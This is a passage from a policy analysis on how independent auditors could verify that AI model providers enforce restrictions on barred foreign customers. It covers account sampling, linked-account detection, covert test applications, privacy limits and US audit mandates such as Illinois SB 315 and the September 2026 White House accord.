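Sampling by request selects accounts in proportion to their use. Alibaba's accounts made 43 times as many requests as an ordinary account, so they would be drawn 43 times as often. Moonshot's accounts made fewer requests than average, so they would be drawn less often than if every account had an equal chance. Sampling only by request would tend to miss the customers who spread their requests most thinly across accounts, so a good audit would also sample accounts with equal probability. It would sample business accounts separately, because otherwise a few large software companies would make up much of the sample.

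### Linked accounts and the people behind resellers

Reviewing a random sample of accounts one by one can't show that hundreds of them belong to one operator. To find such groups, the auditor would search all the logs for the shared payments, timing and wording that exposed the February campaigns, and compare the results with the groups the provider had already found.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many groups both have missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the provider knew of 100 groups and the auditor, working independently, finds 80, of which the provider already knew 60, or three-quarters. If the provider found the same share of all groups, there are about 133 in total. The auditor found 20 that the provider missed, so together they have found 120 and both have missed about 13.

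The true number is probably higher, because two searches for the same signs tend to miss the same well-hidden groups. Customers can avoid the search by keeping their accounts completely separate, though this takes time and money. A provider can weaken the search by handing over logs without the payment data. A match alone doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

If an account belongs to a reseller, the auditor has to trace a sample of its requests to the users who made them. If there are three businesses between the developer and the user, and each can identify its own customer for 80 percent of requests, the auditor will be able to trace only about half of the sample (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 percent). The remainder shows how much of the traffic comes from users nobody can name. The auditor would need a separate agreement with Amazon to cover customers on its Bedrock service.

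The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips similarly "looks through the direct customer", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. A developer's contracts with its resellers could require similar records.

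A reseller's paperwork is weaker evidence than a traced request. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to have written programmes, which would have shown that they had procedures but not that anyone followed them.

### Test applications and what follows an alert

The auditor should also apply for accounts as a barred customer might, because files can't show how a provider treats a customer who lies to it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman used this method in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as various kinds of customer, including likely money launderers, they emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up shell companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all.

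An auditor would need the provider's written permission. The applicants would have to be real people and businesses willing to take part, since forging a passport is a crime. Some applicants should disclose everything, to test whether staff apply the rule correctly to, say, a subsidiary with a Chinese parent. Others should leave out the parent, to test whether anyone looks for it. The test also needs permitted customers who look suspicious, such as a Russian engineer who lives in Berlin, because otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everybody.

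Only a few senior people at the provider should know about the test, because reviewers who expect it can be more careful that month. The sample will also be small. If the provider refuses all 30 barred applicants in the test, it could still be accepting almost 10 percent of such applicants overall. The test also does not cover access through stolen keys or resellers, since those users never fill in an application.

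The auditor can also pick past alerts at random and read how staff handled each one. The useful facts are how long the provider took to act, how many requests it answered in the meantime and whether the same operator came back. Anthropic's figure of under two hours describes its fastest bans, so an auditor would also want the typical delay and the longest ones. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, a two-day delay would have let the operators collect nearly 6 million more answers.

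A provider can eliminate its backlog by raising the threshold for an alert, so the auditor needs the history of that setting. The auditor should also re-verify some of the customers the provider banned, because only this step would show how many émigrés and honest programmers were excluded by mistake. A count of failed verifications, like the one in the 2024 proposal, would be a useful starting point.

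### What audits have achieved in banking and export control

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* models its scheme on banking, which is also a useful comparison for audits. US banks must have an independent party test their anti-money-laundering controls. The tester examines customer files, checks that the monitoring system receives every transaction, and reviews how staff handled alerts. This is close to the procedure described for an AI provider.

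These tests have a mixed record. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to breaking US money-laundering laws in 2024, the Justice Department said that regulators and the bank's internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring. The bank still left the system largely unchanged for years, until prosecutors became involved. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it failed to monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume. An auditor of an AI provider's customer checks would currently have no regulator to turn to if the company ignored the findings.

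TD Bank may be an unfair example, since a bank that quietly fixes a problem after an audit doesn't make the news. But the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze only around 0.2 percent of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. That figure also reflects the work of police and courts, so it can't be blamed on auditors, but it shows that a lot of laundering can continue despite extensive checks.

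In export control, BIS officials can visit a foreign buyer to check whether a licensed machine is where the exporter said it would be. Covert tests have shown how easily somebody can avoid the licence altogether. *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the agency's investigators used a front company and false identities to buy sensitive equipment inside the United States, then posted dummy versions abroad undetected. The purchases were legal because a domestic buyer needed no licence, so an audit of the sellers' files might have found nothing wrong.

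An auditor of model access has a log of almost everything the customer did with the product, which auditors who track machines or bank transfers lack. But the auditor has more trouble tracing the model's answers afterwards. A machine has a serial number, and a bank transfer leaves a record at the receiving bank, but an answer can end up in a training set that no outsider has a record of.

### Records the auditor may not be able to see

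US banks and exporters generally have to keep their records for five years, whereas OpenAI ordinarily keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. An auditor could still check older conversations by collecting a small sample every month and keeping it sealed until the audit. But the provider would then be keeping some conversations longer than it had promised customers, so it would have to change its terms first.

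Customers with zero data retention are harder to audit because there is no stored text to sample. The provider could run an automated check as each request arrives and keep only the result. The auditor could test that check by sending it requests whose correct results are already known. However, nobody could search past requests for a warning sign discovered later.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits what a provider can show an auditor. It applies to American providers that serve customers in Europe, and it requires a legal basis for sharing those customers' records. A US government order is not enough by itself, because a legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law. The provider could argue that it has a legitimate interest in enforcing its own rules, but it would have to weigh this against the customer's privacy and share no more than the audit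 needs. This argument is much easier to make for 2,500 files than for 10 million. The regulation also gives extra protection to face scans from identity checks and restricts transfers of data to foreign authorities. An auditor who intended to pass European customers' passports to BIS would therefore need separate legal advice.

The provider will also want to protect its trade secrets. Its customer list is valuable to competitors, and a description of its detection methods would help anyone trying to evade them. An Illinois law on AI audits, SB 315, offers a compromise. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. It also lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's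 premises.

A company could make an audit useless by restricting what the auditor can see, for example by withholding reseller accounts. California's AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), partly remedies this by requiring the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. A reader would then at least learn that the auditor hadn't seen those accounts.

### Checks that reveal less

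Some technical methods let an auditor test records without reading or copying them. The 2024 proposal encouraged cloud companies to develop such methods together. According to AGORA, the Commerce Department would have looked more favourably on a company's request for an exemption from the identity checks if the company belonged to a group developing these methods.

One method is to compare hashed identifiers. A hash function turns a passport number or email address into a random-looking string of characters, and the same input always produces the same string. Two providers can therefore exchange hashes to find which banned customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

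Simple hashing does not fully hide the data. An ordinary computer can quickly hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers and find the ones that match. Providers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash, or by using a protocol that reveals only the matches. Both methods can still miss a company whose name is written with "Ltd" in one list and "Limited" in the other, because the two spellings produce completely different hashes. They also miss a customer who uses a new identity.

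The auditor can also write a query and have the provider run it on its own machines. The query might count the accounts that have a German billing address but connect mostly from Hong Kong, and the provider would release only the total. The provider would have to limit the number of queries, because an auditor who gets totals with and without one customer can compare them to learn about that customer. It might also suppress small totals, but a rule that hides any number below ten would hide a group of nine such accounts.

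This method assumes that the provider runs the query honestly on the full data. The auditor can test that assumption by creating accounts that should appear in the total, as long as the provider can't identify them.

Tamper-evident logs help an auditor detect whether the provider changed its records before the audit. Each new entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the provider sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening. If somebody deletes a 10 March entry in June, every later hash changes and no longer matches the ones the auditor holds, so the auditor can detect the change without having read any of the log.

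A log's hashes will match even if the provider never recorded a request or recorded it under a false name, because hashes only detect changes made after an entry is recorded. To look for missing entries, the auditor could send 1,000 test requests and check that each one appears in the log. If all of them do, the provider is probably leaving out less than 0.3 percent of requests of that kind. This test would not catch a provider that deliberately left out one particular customer's requests.

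### Who has the authority to look

As of December 2026, none of the main US audit mandates expressly covers a developer's restrictions on foreign customers.

BIS would be the obvious outside auditor because it can require companies to produce export records, but whether access to a model is an export remains unsettled after the June order. The November chip rule gives BIS more records to inspect, but they are about rented chips and would not identify someone who only queries a model. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to expand BIS's authority to services that foreign companies provide, and there are signs of a split within the government over whether to issue it.

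Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only US AI law with such a requirement, though a draft federal bill would have the government license organisations to do similar work. The engrossed Illinois text applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result.

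That audit concerns catastrophic risks, which the text defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. It must also publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model, but the text doesn't mention who may use it.

An audit could still cover a customer restriction indirectly. If Anthropic stated in its framework that it limits Mythos to approved organisations to prevent serious cyberattacks, the auditor would have to check whether the company had actually limited access. The audit would cover a ban on Russian-owned customers only if Anthropic included that in the framework too. Developers might prefer to leave such promises out, because an auditor could find them in breach of anything they include.

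California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. From 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state, but the term includes only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, also concerns compliance with state law. Restrictions on foreign customers come from federal orders and the companies' own contracts, so an audit of them would normally fall outside both laws. A provider that wanted a credible audit could still copy AB 1405's conditions, such as barring auditors from assessing their own work and requiring them to keep their evidence for at least ten years.

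The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a broader promise of outside review. The six companies that signed it agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator who checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls it describes deal with what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and with stopping models from breaking into other systems. The accord doesn't mention barred customers, although the quoted words, read alone, could include customer checks.

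The accord is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that relies on what Trump called "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets no common testing method and has no government-appointed auditor, so two companies could both claim to have passed after very different tests. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells this kind of assurance, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors.

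A developer could also invite embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for months with much the same access as its staff. They could see alerts as they come in and read prompts before the logs expire, which an annual auditor can't. The company would also find it harder to behave unusually well for that long. But evaluators who share an office with the staff may come to adopt their views, and the company can end the arrangement. Evaluators who test a model's behaviour don't normally need to see customers' passports, so their agreement would have to give them access to customer records explicitly.
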